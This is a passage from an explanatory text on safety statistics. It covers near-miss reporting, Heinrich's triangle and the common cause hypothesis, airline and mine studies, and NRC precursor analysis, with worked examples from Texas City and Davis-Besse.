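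GAO judged that the survey's planning and sampling met accepted standards, with some limitations. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) was more critical. It criticised the structure and wording of the questions, found implausible answers in the data, and advised against using the data for rates or trends.

The two verdicts are compatible, because random sampling controls who answers but not whether the answers are right. Wrong answers distort the estimated rate most when events are rare. Suppose the pilots in a survey have had 20 engine failures between them, and one interviewer types 30 where a pilot said 3. The total becomes 47, and the apparent rate more than doubles. A pilot who remembers last year's near miss as last month's will also inflate the recent rate. The failure of NAOMS is a better argument for testing questions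 and checking answers early than for giving up on random surveys.

### Estimating the events that nobody reported

The most direct remedy is to audit a sample, as the American inspector general did. Auditors find events independently, check what share of them are in the reporting system, and divide the total number of reports by that share, the capture rate, to estimate how many events occurred. In the airline example, 150 reports and a capture rate of 25 percent give an estimate of 600 near misses.

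But small audits give very rough estimates. If auditors find 40 near misses and ten of them are in the reporting system, the estimated capture rate is 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 40 percent. The airline could then have had from about 370 to 1,060 near misses, so the audit could not confirm even that near misses had fallen from the previous year's 1,000. Auditors also need a separate capture rate for each type of event, because a rate averaged over falls and catheter infections, for example, would be badly wrong for both.

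Another remedy, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two incomplete sources. Ecologists use the method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. With incidents, the formula is:

estimated total = (events in source A × events in source B) ÷ events in both

Suppose nurses report 60 drug errors in a hospital, pharmacists separately find 50, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The nurses reported 20 of the pharmacists' 50, or 40 percent. If they reported the same share of all drug errors, the total would be 150. The two lists contain 90 different errors, so about 60 would be on neither list.

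This calculation assumes that the sources are independent, so that an error on one list is as likely as any other error to be on the second. In practice, both groups tend to find the obvious errors, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a hospital has 100 obvious errors, of which each group finds 60 percent, and 200 subtle ones, of which each finds 10 percent. Each list will contain about 80 errors, with about 38 in common, and the formula will give a total of 168 instead of the true 300. If the sources specialise in different kinds of event, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

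The Dutch figures show how unreliable capture-recapture is with small numbers. Staff reported ten adverse events, patients reported nine, and one was common to both, so the formula gives a total of 90. Reviewers had found 498 in the records. The estimate may be too low because staff and patients both tended to report conspicuous events, or it may be low by chance. Even if the two sources were independent, there was about a one in six chance that they would share at least one of the 498 events. With two events in common the estimate would have been 45, and with none the formula would not have produced an estimate. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues did not use capture-recapture, and the overlap is too small to justify using it.

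An easier approach is to follow the trend within a stable group of reporters instead of estimating the total. An analyst might include only airlines that contributed throughout the period, keep the definitions fixed and divide the reports by those airlines' flights. The trend can then be useful even if the share of events reported is low, as long as that share stays about the same. The analyst would have to start a new series whenever the rules changed, as they did when Denmark began protecting reporters in 2001.

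Nobody can be sure that the capture rate has stayed the same, but the pattern of reports offers clues. If reports of every kind rise by half in the same month, people have probably become more willing to report. If only reports of misread clearances at one airport rise, a real problem there is more likely, unless a recent crash or safety bulletin has drawn attention to such errors. Ten of the administrators interviewed for the 2012 hospital study said they found such data hard to interpret. Occasionally auditing even a modest sample would help them distinguish an increase in events from an increase in reporting.

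## Do near misses predict serious accidents?

Even if an airline counted every near miss, it would still need a reason to think that the count was related to crashes. The usual reason comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he reviewed 75,000 injury and illness cases for the book, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. He estimated that if the same person has the same kind of accident 330 times, 300 will cause no injury, 29 will cause a minor injury and one will cause a disabling injury. These numbers became the three layers of Heinrich's triangle.

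People have used the triangle to support three claims. The first is that minor and major events occur in a fixed ratio. The second, the common cause hypothesis, is that near misses and serious accidents have the same pattern of causes. The third is that an organisation that cuts its minor events will also cut its major ones. None of these claims follows from the others, though people often treat them as one.

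### Ratios and causes

The fixed ratio is the easiest claim to dismiss. Wright collects several later attempts to measure it, and their results differ widely. Frank Bird analysed more than 1.7 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 600 harmless incidents, 30 cases of property damage and 10 minor injuries for every serious injury. A German study estimated about 70,000 near accidents for each death. Accidents among railway maintenance workers hardly fit a triangle at all, since a train usually either misses a worker or kills them. Nobody can recheck Heinrich's own figures, because researchers have no access to his database (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, *Heinrich Revisited*, 2020).

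Even a stable ratio would not show that minor and serious injuries share causes. Suppose a factory's hand tools cause 29 minor injuries every year and its boiler causes one disabling injury. The ratio matches Heinrich's, but safer tools would not prevent the boiler injuries. Accidents can also share causes without a stable ratio. Wright gives the example of a level crossing, where collisions may have the same causes every time but vary in severity with the speed and weight of the train and the number of people aboard.

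Reducing minor events also may not prevent major ones, even if they share causes. If haste causes both cut hands and falls from scaffolding, the company has to remove the haste to reduce both, because thicker gloves will reduce only the cuts.

Heinrich did have some evidence about causes. He sorted 50,000 accidents by cause, and categories such as inattention and faulty instruction made up similar shares of the major, minor and no-injury accidents. But he assigned only one cause to each accident, apparently did all the sorting himself, and reported no check on his judgements. The chart disappeared from later editions without explanation. The 1980 edition, which has Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, rejected the common cause hypothesis. It reported that handling materials accounted for 25 percent of temporary disabilities but only 6 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities.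 Electricity accounted for 13 percent of those deaths and permanent disabilities, and hardly any of the lesser injuries.

Wright replies that the 1980 edition confused the frequency and severity of accidents with their causes. The edition's figures sort accidents by type, and different types can share an underlying cause, such as poor training. But a manager who wants to know what is likely to kill someone still needs to know about electricity, which would rarely appear in a list of minor injuries.

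The same edition reported that the frequency of injuries in the United States had fallen by 80 percent in 40 years, while deaths and permanent total disabilities had fallen by 67 percent. It interpreted this as evidence that efforts to reduce frequency had only partly succeeded in reducing severity. Wright thinks it shows that frequency and severity are related. The figures are weak evidence for either view, because better machines and changing jobs over those 40 years could have reduced both without one reduction causing the other.

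### Testing for shared causes

Wright found that most earlier tests of the common cause hypothesis had not compared causes. A study of a Shell plant in Texas, for example, compared what workers were doing when they got hurt. Assembling or dismantling equipment accounted for 29 percent of major injuries and 28 percent of minor ones, but these figures don't show whether the major and minor injuries had the same causes.

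For her own test, Wright used 240 incidents from one British train company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. The incidents came from formal inquiries, managers' investigations of trains that had passed red signals, and CIRAS, the confidential scheme she had helped to build. She coded each incident for 21 possible causal factors, assigning 750 codes in total, and compared each factor's share of the codes at the three levels of severity.

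Only three factors differed significantly between near misses and cases of death or injury, and Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support". Knowledge-based errors, which people make when they reason through an unfamiliar situation with wrong or incomplete knowledge, made up 10.2 percent of the codes for deaths and injuries and 2.3 percent of those for near misses. The corresponding shares were 7.7 and 0.7 percent for training problems, and 16.6 and 6.9 percent for problems with procedures.

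The difference was larger than "three of 21" suggests. Together, these three factors accounted for about a third of the causes of deaths and injuries but only a tenth of the causes of near misses. A manager who set priorities from the near misses would have ranked training near the bottom.

Wright suspects that the investigations may have produced some of this difference. Managers investigated the serious incidents in more depth and were used to looking for problems with training and procedures. A driver who reports his own near miss may never realise that he misunderstood something. If she is right, near misses and serious incidents could still have the same underlying causes, but the near-miss reports would leave out many of them.

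The lack of a significant difference for 18 factors is weak evidence that they are equally common among the causes of near misses and serious incidents. Two of them came up too rarely for Wright to test. For the rest, the 17 most serious incidents supplied only 78 codes. Suppose a factor makes up 5 percent of the causes of near misses and 10 percent of the causes of deaths and injuries. With samples of this size and Wright's strict threshold, a test would miss that doubling about three times in four. The strict threshold was reasonable, because anyone who makes many comparisons will find some differences by luck, but it also made real differences harder to detect. Her test also treated the codes as independent, although each incident usually supplied several, so the effective sample was even smaller.

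The coding scheme can also make near misses and accidents look alike. If an analyst had only one category, "human error", their causes would match perfectly. Wright's 21 factors are much finer, but "attention" can still cover many different lapses, and when she combined the factors into four broad groups, no significant difference remained. Coding mistakes obscure differences further. In a trial on 14 incidents, two coders agreed on 29 codes and disagreed on eight.

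A later study, *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), compared accidents and near misses on the Dutch rail network that involved a single type of event, a train running a red signal (a "signal passed at danger", or SPAD). The pattern of causes was the same in both. The hypothesis ought to do well here, because a driver presumably misses a red signal for much the same reasons whether or not there is another train ahead.

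The evidence from aviation is harder to interpret. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, analysed 16 reports by French air accident investigators. They used AcciMap, which maps the factors behind an event, from the cockpit up to the airline and its regulators. They mapped both the factors that contributed to each near miss and those that stopped it from becoming an accident. The two sets were similar in number and came from similar levels of the system, which they took as support for the hypothesis. But all 16 events were near misses, and having similar numbers of factors at similar levels is a much looser standard than having the same causes. They also thought that the factors might influence one another differently in near misses and accidents.

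### Do airlines with more incidents have more deaths?

Researchers can also test whether minor events predict crashes without determining the causes of either. If they do, airlines with more minor events should have more passenger deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this for the major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996 in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000).

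They measured an airline's death risk as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed:

death risk = sum of the proportions of passengers killed on each flight ÷ number of flights

A crash that kills everyone aboard adds 1 to the sum, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. Barnett and Wang then correlated this risk with each airline's rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures. All the correlations were negative:

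- incidents only: −0.10
- incidents and accidents: −0.21
- accidents only: −0.29
- serious accidents only: −0.34

Airlines with more nonfatal events therefore had, if anything, a lower death risk. Barnett (1997) had already remarked in *Up Where We Belong?* that removing the minor events made the indicator worse, although one would expect it to improve.

Differences in the share of events that airlines report might explain the figure for incidents, since a more open airline may report more of them. They are a less convincing explanation for accidents, because an airline can't easily hide an event that involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, as the official definition requires.

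A better explanation is that the measured death risks were mostly noise. From 1987 to 1996, the large national carriers had only 15 accidents that killed passengers. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other carriers combined, but Barnett and Wang calculated that if all the carriers had been equally safe, the unluckiest would still have done as badly as USAir 11 percent of the time. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. Barnett and Wang concluded that the data gave no significant evidence that the carriers differed in safety.

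That conclusion undermines the correlations. If luck produced most of the differences in death risk, no indicator could have tracked them closely. If real differences in safety accounted for a tenth of the variation in measured death risk, even an indicator that tracked real safety perfectly would have an expected correlation with it of only about 0.32. The negative correlations are also well within the range of chance. With ten airlines, for example, two unrelated measures would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.34 about a third of the time. The four correlations are also not independent, because they use the same airlines, the same deaths and overlapping sets of events.

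Barnett and Wang nevertheless concluded that data on nonfatal events "are not helpful in measuring current safety performance". Their results show that ranking airlines by incident rate is not a reliable way to compare the risk of dying on them, but they don't show that incidents and crashes are unrelated. A study would need many more fatal events to settle that.

### Evidence from American mines

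In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore followed more than 27,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine with more near misses and injuries in one year was more likely to have a fatal event in the next. American mines must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and fires, even when nobody gets hurt, and the study treated these as near misses. It found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

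The table gives the factor by which the odds of a fatal event rose with each additional event in the previous year. The adjusted figures account for hours worked at the mine and other types of event. The last column comes from Moore and colleagues, who analysed the same data.

| Event in the previous year | Odds of a fatal event | Adjusted odds | Leading source of such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 | Handling materials (46%) |
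| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01, not significant | Handling materials (34%) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01, not significant | Handling materials (35%) |
| Near miss | × 1.08 | × 1.02 | Roof falls (73%) |

Most of the apparent predictive power came from the size of the mine, because bigger mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. In the adjusted model, a mine with ten times the working hours of another had about six times the odds of a fatal event. Yorio and Moore present both adjusted and unadjusted figures because they worry that adjusting for hours could hide real effects. The unadjusted figures are useful for identifying where the next death is likely to happen, as an inspector might want to do, and the adjusted figures are better for judging whether a mine is more dangerous than others of its size.

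Near misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment, but only slightly. If each one raises the odds by 2 percent, it takes about 35 additional near misses to double them. The ordinary injuries that make up the bulk of most safety statistics did not detectably predict deaths. The total number of working days lost was a better predictor. Mines that had lost or restricted more than 100 days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal event the next year as similar-sized mines that had lost none.

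The near misses were also very different from the deaths they predicted. Powered haulage, which includes vehicles and conveyors, accounted for 29 percent of deaths, more than any other source, but less than half a percent of near misses. Mines do not have to report a truck that narrowly misses a miner, so most of the near misses in these data were roof falls, which happen in underground mines. Nearly half the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, and the models did not adjust for the type of mine. Some of the link between near misses and deaths may therefore exist only because underground mining is more dangerous.

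This study is much better evidence that lesser events can predict deaths than the airline correlations are. It doesn't show that the events share causes, or that preventing roof falls in a mine would reduce how many people are run over by trucks.

### Texas City

BP relied on the wrong kind of minor event. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the agency's urging, BP set up and funded an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) called the explosion one of the most serious workplace disasters in the United States.

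The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and similar injuries to individual workers, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and tanks and preventing fires and explosions. BP had greatly improved its injury rates and wrongly took this to mean that its process safety was acceptable. The panel wrote that relying on injury data had helped to create "a false sense of confidence" (quoted in the blog Spewing Forth, 2007).

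Slips and explosions require different barriers. Handrails, good boots and dry floors prevent falls. Intact pipes, working instruments, relief valves and operators who understand the process prevent explosions. A company can improve the first set for years without improving the second.

Injury totals also hide process problems because slips are much more common. Suppose a refinery has 98 injuries a year from slips and handling and two from chemical leaks. If slip and handling injuries halve while leak injuries double, the total falls from 100 to 53, even though the risk of an explosion may have doubled.

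This wasn't unique to BP. Wright cites a 1993 study of chemical plants that found little or no correlation, within companies or between them, between leaks and injuries that kept people off work. At a Dutch chemical plant, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that nearly all such injuries happened during activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. Wright discounts the 1993 study as a test of the common cause hypothesis because it counted events without examining their causes. But the lack of correlation is what matters when injury rates are used to judge the risk of an explosion, as BP's managers were doing.

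BP also had better evidence available. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, the panel's consultants found that the company had ignored dangerously thin pipes, let equipment tests fall overdue and failed to learn from near misses at all five of its US refineries. An overdue test of a safety device is far less noticeable than a broken ankle, but it is much better evidence of the risk of an explosion.

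### When a near miss is informative

Hale proposed replacing Heinrich's single triangle with a separate one for each type of event. A leak that operators contain would then be in the same triangle as an explosion, but not a fall on the stairs. Even Manuele, a prominent critic of the idea that fewer minor injuries mean fewer serious ones, recommends studying near misses and serious injuries that could easily have been deaths.

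So a near miss is evidence about a serious accident only if it involves the same hazard. The United descent at Dulles involved the same ambiguous clearance and the same high ground as the crash that killed the people on TWA 514 six weeks later. BP's slips and falls did not involve the hazard that caused its serious accident.

The near miss must also have tested the same barriers. If a relief valve stops a dangerous rise in pressure, the event is evidence about the valve and about every barrier that failed before it. An operator's discovery of a faulty gauge during a routine inspection is useful, but it is not evidence about whether the valve would have worked.

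Near misses are least useful where little can stop an error from becoming an accident, because few such errors end as near misses. Wright describes a traffic study in which observers counted 665 conflicts, or near collisions, in three days at a site that had seen 378 crashes in five years. Left turns accounted for 142 of the crashes but very few of the conflicts. If the observers saw five left-turn conflicts, that rate over five years would give about 20 conflicts per left-turn crash, compared with about 1,700 per crash of any other kind. Perhaps drivers who misjudged a left turn had little chance to recover. Three days is a short time to watch for rare events, but a planner who relied on the conflicts would have overlooked the most dangerous movement on the road. Knowledge-based errors on the railway may be similar, since a train driver who doesn't know he is wrong has no reason to correct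 himself.

Finally, the near miss must have had the potential for comparable harm, which usually means it involved a similar amount of energy. A study of blood transfusions that Wright reviews partly supports this condition. The study compared 371 near misses and actual events, rating the near misses by the harm they could have done. The two groups had significantly different causes only where the actual or potential outcome was harmless. But the study used a very strict threshold for significance, so it could easily have missed differences among the more serious events.

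Potential harm is difficult to judge. When CIRAS asked train drivers to rate what could have happened, they rated a third of the reported incidents as potentially fatal. Some drivers may have exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, and others may have imagined everything going wrong at once. CIRAS staff tried their own rating scale, but it proved unreliable. Any method that gives more weight to more serious near misses has the same problem.

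The potential for harm can also depend on factors unrelated to the error. A driver who passes a red signal where no other train can cross his path has put nobody in danger of a collision, and the railway records the event as having no potential for damage. Yet he may have missed the signal for the same reason as a driver at a busy junction. His report is therefore good evidence about why drivers miss signals, though it is a poor guide to how often they will hit another train.

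## How can near misses be turned into an estimate of accident risk?

An organisation that has never had an accident can calculate an upper bound on its risk without near-miss data. If every operation independently has the same chance p of an accident, the chance of completing n operations without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate. After 10,000 operations without an accident, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the chance of such a record would be less than 5 percent.

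The bound falls too slowly to be much use for very safe systems. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain that safety guidelines limit core damage, in which a reactor's fuel starts to melt, to once in 10,000 reactor-years at old plants and once in 100,000 at new ones. The world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by then. Even if none had suffered core damage, the bound would still have been once in 5,000 reactor-years. Confirming the limit for new plants from a clean record alone would take 400 reactors running for 750 years without core damage.

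Five reactors had suffered core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This gives an average of one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about one per 10,000 to one per 1,000. The average combines reactors of very different designs and ages, so it is a poor guide to the risk at any particular plant today.

### From near misses to an accident rate

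Precursor analysis tries to estimate accident risk from near misses by breaking an accident into steps. The analyst draws the path from an initiating failure to the accident, with the barriers in order, and marks which barriers failed in each incident. The analyst then estimates the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too.

Suppose a machine has completed 10,000 operations, and 20 of them involved an initiating failure, such as a dangerous rise in pressure. The first barrier, an alarm, failed in four of those 20 cases. The second, an automatic shutdown, worked all four times, so there were no accidents. The accident rate is a product of three quantities:

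accident rate = initiating failures per operation × chance that the alarm fails × chance that the shutdown fails once the alarm has failed

The first two are easy to estimate, and their product is 20/10,000 × 4/20 = 0.0004. The third is harder to estimate because the shutdown worked in all four cases, which doesn't show that it can't fail.

Bayesian statistics deals with this by starting from a prior, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. When little is known, analysts often use the Jeffreys prior, which is equivalent to having already seen half a failure and half a success. The estimated chance that the shutdown fails is then 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the estimated accident rate is 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000.

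This estimate is much lower than the upper bound of 0.0003, but comparing a best estimate with an upper bound is misleading. For a fair comparison, the analyst can apply the Jeffreys prior directly to the accident record. No accidents in 10,000 operations gives 0.5/10,001, or about 0.00005, which is almost the same answer. The analyst has learned from the near misses how often the alarm fails, but they have barely changed the estimate of the total risk.

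If the alarm had failed k times and the shutdown had always worked, the estimate would be k/10,000 × 0.5/(k + 1), which is close to 0.00005 unless k is very small. More near misses make the shutdown look more reliable, but they also make the machine look more dependent on it, and these two effects nearly cancel.

Precursor analysis is much more powerful when there is also evidence about the last barrier from other sources. Suppose engineers have also tested the shutdown 95 times without a failure. Together with the four real cases, that makes 99 successes. The added tests reduce the estimated chance of failure by a factor of 20, to 0.5/100 = 0.005, which lowers the estimated accident rate to 2 in a million.

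A big advantage of this method over simply counting incidents is that some missing reports don't change the estimate. Suppose staff report all four alarm failures but only four of the 16 events that the alarm stopped. The analyst then counts eight initiating failures, with the alarm failing in half of them, and calculates 8/10,000 × 4/8 = 0.0004, the same as before. The analyst has overestimated how often the alarm fails and underestimated how often initiating failures occur, but the two errors cancel out.

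If reports of the closest calls are missing, the risk estimate will be too low. For example, if staff conceal two of the four alarm failures, the estimate that includes the tests falls by about half, to 1 in a million. An analyst can't assume that staff will at least report the closest calls, because American hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm in incident reports.

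The choice of prior also affects the estimate. A uniform prior, which treats every failure chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, puts the shutdown's chance of failure at 1/101 instead of 0.5/100, which nearly doubles the estimated accident rate. More successful tests would lower both estimates, but one would remain about twice the other until the shutdown failed at least once.

### The nuclear precursor program

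The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used precursor analysis since 1979, according to Gnoni and Saleh. It assesses the last barriers using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each part of a plant fails and combines the results to calculate the chance of core damage. The estimates come from the records of thousands of pumps, valves and generators, which serve the same purpose as the 95 tests of the made-up machine.

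NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff screen every event report that plant operators must file and analyse the ones that might matter. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, they calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was only out of order for a while, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage during that time.

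A faulty condition counts as a precursor if it raises the calculated probability by at least one in a million. Any event or condition whose result reaches one in 10,000 is an "important" precursor, and at one in 1,000 it is "significant".

According to Hunter (2025), *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. Inspectors identified a tenth, a failed emergency diesel generator for which the operator had issued no event report. The event reports therefore missed a precursor despite a legal duty to report and inspectors at every plant.

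The number of precursors is not a good measure of risk, because the threshold for counting a disturbance varies between plants. In July 2024, a reactor at South Texas lost its outside power and shut down, with a 4 in a million chance of core damage, and the NRC counted it as a precursor. The NRC did not count a transformer fire that shut down the Waterford plant that March. The chance of core damage there was higher, at 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

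The risk is also unevenly spread. From 2015 to 2024 NRC identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten years of the program. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Hunter found no upward trend and took this as evidence that plants were managing risk effectively. But a trend in the total risk would depend mainly on when those two events happened, and two events are too few to establish a trend. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, which ties the program's record, but even that rise was not statistically significant.

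Wheatley and colleagues estimate an accident rate by adding up the precursors' probabilities of core damage and dividing by the number of reactor-years. In the made-up example, four alarm failures with a 0.1 chance of an accident each add up to 0.4 accidents in 10,000 operations, or 0.00004 per operation, the same as before. The analyst could instead score all 20 initiating failures at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 each, which also adds up to 0.4. But the analyst must not add the four alarm failures scored at 0.1 to the other 16 events scored at 0.02, because that would count much of the risk twice.

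Wheatley and colleagues estimated about 0.6 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for American reactors from 1980 onwards, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. That range is too narrow because it reflects only chance variation in the number and seriousness of precursors, not possible errors in the probability that the NRC assigned to each one.

They also found that the rate dropped about a hundredfold after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and credited the drop to the safety improvements that followed. Some of it may have come from better models. A history of the program in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) acknowledges that the models used for events from 1969 to 1981 were "less than adequate".

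### Davis-Besse

One of the most serious precursors in the program's history occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In February 2002, workers inspected the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel and found that three had cracked and were leaking. One nozzle came loose during the repair. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the lid. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless steel lining held in the reactor's high-pressure water. According to NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

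Later that year the operator found two more problems. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the emergency sump, the basin that collects spilled water after a leak so that pumps can recycle it to keep cooling the reactor. Debris in that water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. All three problems had existed together for at least a year, so the NRC calculated how much they had raised the chance of core damage over one year.

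The most dangerous path began with the lining giving way and opening a large hole. NRC put the chance of this at 0.03 for the year, compared with 5 in a million for a large break under normal conditions. Nobody could measure how close the lining had come to bursting, so NRC asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it might have grown, then simulated many possible histories and counted how often the lining failed.

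The next step was the sump. Reasonable estimates of the chance that it would clog after a large break ran from 0.1 to 0.4, and NRC used the geometric mean, 0.2. Finally, it put the chance that the operators would fail to restore cooling at 0.8. The whole path therefore had this probability:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

The NRC's own figure was 0.0044, because its model used an hourly rate of large breaks that equals slightly less than 0.03 a year. Adding the other paths and subtracting the plant's normal risk gave 0.006, or about one chance in 170. The normal risk for a year was 0.000063, so Davis-Besse had run at about a hundred times its usual risk.

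The NRC did not calculate a formal margin of error, because its methods for estimating breaks and sump failures did not provide one. It reran the analysis with different assumptions instead.

| Assumptions | Added chance of core damage over the year |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.006 |
| Lowest and highest estimates for breaks in the lid | 0.003 to 0.03 |
| Traditional figure for sump failure | 0.002 |
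| Sump certain to fail, with no recovery | 0.04 |
| Corroded lid alone, with sump and pumps normal | 0.0006 |
| Cracked nozzles alone, with sump and pumps normal | 0.00005 |

NRC considered it unrealistic to assume that the sump would certainly fail, and included that case only for information. The other cases that combine all three problems give estimates from 0.002 to 0.03, all above the threshold for a significant precursor. The conclusion that Davis-Besse was in serious danger is therefore much more reliable than the specific estimate of 0.006.

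The history of the sump figure is a good reason to be cautious about the other figures. A government risk study in 1975 put the chance of a clogged sump at one in a million, with no significant explanation. By 1989 the figure was 50 in a million, which NRC later adopted in its standard models. For a large break at Davis-Besse, NRC used 0.2, 4,000 times higher. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that agency staff thought a clogged sump was unlikely to be a significant threat if the lid had failed, but the final analysis included it in the most dangerous path.

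### Barriers that fail together

The sump was so important because several barriers depended on it. Davis-Besse had two independent emergency cooling systems and a system that sprayed water inside the containment building. After a leak, all three would eventually have had to draw water from the same sump, so one clogged screen could have stopped them all.

The same problem can make the estimate for the made-up machine much too low. Suppose its alarm and shutdown run on the same software, so a bug that silences the alarm often disables the shutdown too. If the shutdown fails half the time once the alarm has failed, the accident rate is 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0002, five times the estimate from the near misses alone. Copies of one AI model that check each other's work could share mistakes in the same way.

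It is also a hundred times the estimate that included the tests. The engineers ran those 95 tests while the alarm was working, so only the four real near misses provide evidence about how the shutdown behaves when the alarm has failed. A shutdown that failed half the time would still have a one in 16 chance of working four times in a row, so four successes don't rule out a serious shared flaw.

The National Academy of Engineering points out that larger collections of precursors can expose dependence that a risk model has missed. Suppose a model treats two pumps as independent, and each fails once in 100 demands. The model then predicts about one joint failure in 10,000 demands. If the records show ten, each kept from becoming an accident by a third barrier, the model has underestimated joint failures by a factor of about ten.

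When data are scarcer, an analyst can estimate the strength of the dependence along with the other unknowns. Bier and Yi (1995) took this approach in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*. It requires a joint prior, which covers several failure chances and how they are related. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) explains why. An accident usually changes a safety system's chance of failing, but that chance is almost certainly correlated with the chance of failure in normal conditions, because the system has the same components in both cases. A series of successful tests should therefore make the analyst more confident that the system will work in an accident, but not as confident as the same number of successes in real accidents would.

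The 1998 paper builds the joint prior with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into one. The analyst specifies one distribution for the system's chance of failure in normal conditions and another for its chance of failure in an accident, then chooses how tightly the copula links them. Tests count for little if the link is loose and for nearly as much as real emergencies if it is tight. The paper applied the method to hypothetical data, so it showed that the calculation works but not that it predicts real accidents. The method also provides no way to determine how tight the link should be, and that choice can easily affect the estimate more than the data do.

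A cruder calculation with only two possibilities shows roughly how this works. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the machine's alarm and shutdown share a serious flaw, in which case the shutdown fails half the time once the alarm has failed. Otherwise it fails 0.5 percent of the time, as the tests suggest. Four successful shutdowns in a row after alarm failures would be much less likely with the flaw than without it, so after seeing them the analyst should lower the chance of a shared flaw to about 1.6 percent.

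The estimated accident rate is then about 5 in a million, compared with 2 in a million if the analyst ignored dependence. About three-fifths of the remaining risk comes from a shared flaw that very probably doesn't exist. If the analyst had started with a 50 percent chance of a shared flaw, the estimate would have been 14 in a million. So for this machine, finding out whether the two barriers share code would be more useful than running another hundred tests of the shutdown.

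### Adjusting for luck

Precursor analysis requires a detailed model of the system, which is expensive to build and may not exist. In *Airlines as Baseball Players*, Barnett proposes a simpler method, adapted from how the Oakland Athletics rated baseball players. He scores each event by the average outcome of similar past events, regardless of its own outcome.

Barnett measures each event in full-crash equivalents, the proportion of passengers killed, which he had used in his earlier work on airlines' death risk. A near miss therefore scores 0. To adjust for luck, he replaces the actual score with the historical average for that type of event. In his hypothetical example, 2 percent of the most serious runway incursions, in which a vehicle or aircraft strays into another's path, end in a collision that kills half the passengers on one airliner, so the average score is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A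 year with seven such incursions and no deaths would score 0.07, as though one crash had killed 7 percent of the passengers aboard.

This method bases its scores on how often each type of event has killed people, whereas the incident rates that failed to predict airline deaths in Barnett's earlier work gave trivial and very dangerous events the same weight. The new scores can also lower a year's total, because a crash that happened through very bad luck counts for less than the number of people it killed. Similarly, NRC gave Three Mile Island a score of 1, meaning certain core damage, because the core did melt. Wheatley and colleagues think this overstates the risk, since a stuck valve could have closed in time.

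Barnett and three MIT undergraduates applied the method to about 5,000 incidents and accidents in American aviation from 1994 to 2008. He gives the death risk per flight on scheduled airlines for four of the years:

| Year | Actual death risk | Luck-adjusted death risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 1999 | 1 in 129 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 2003 | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 10.2 million |
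| 2007 | 0 | 1 in 14.8 million |

The adjusted figures suggest that flying was slightly more dangerous in 1999 than in 1995, and that passengers in 1999 were lucky. Judged by deaths alone, 1999 was about 20 times safer. The adjusted figures also show a more gradual improvement up to 2007, which is more believable than a fall to zero.

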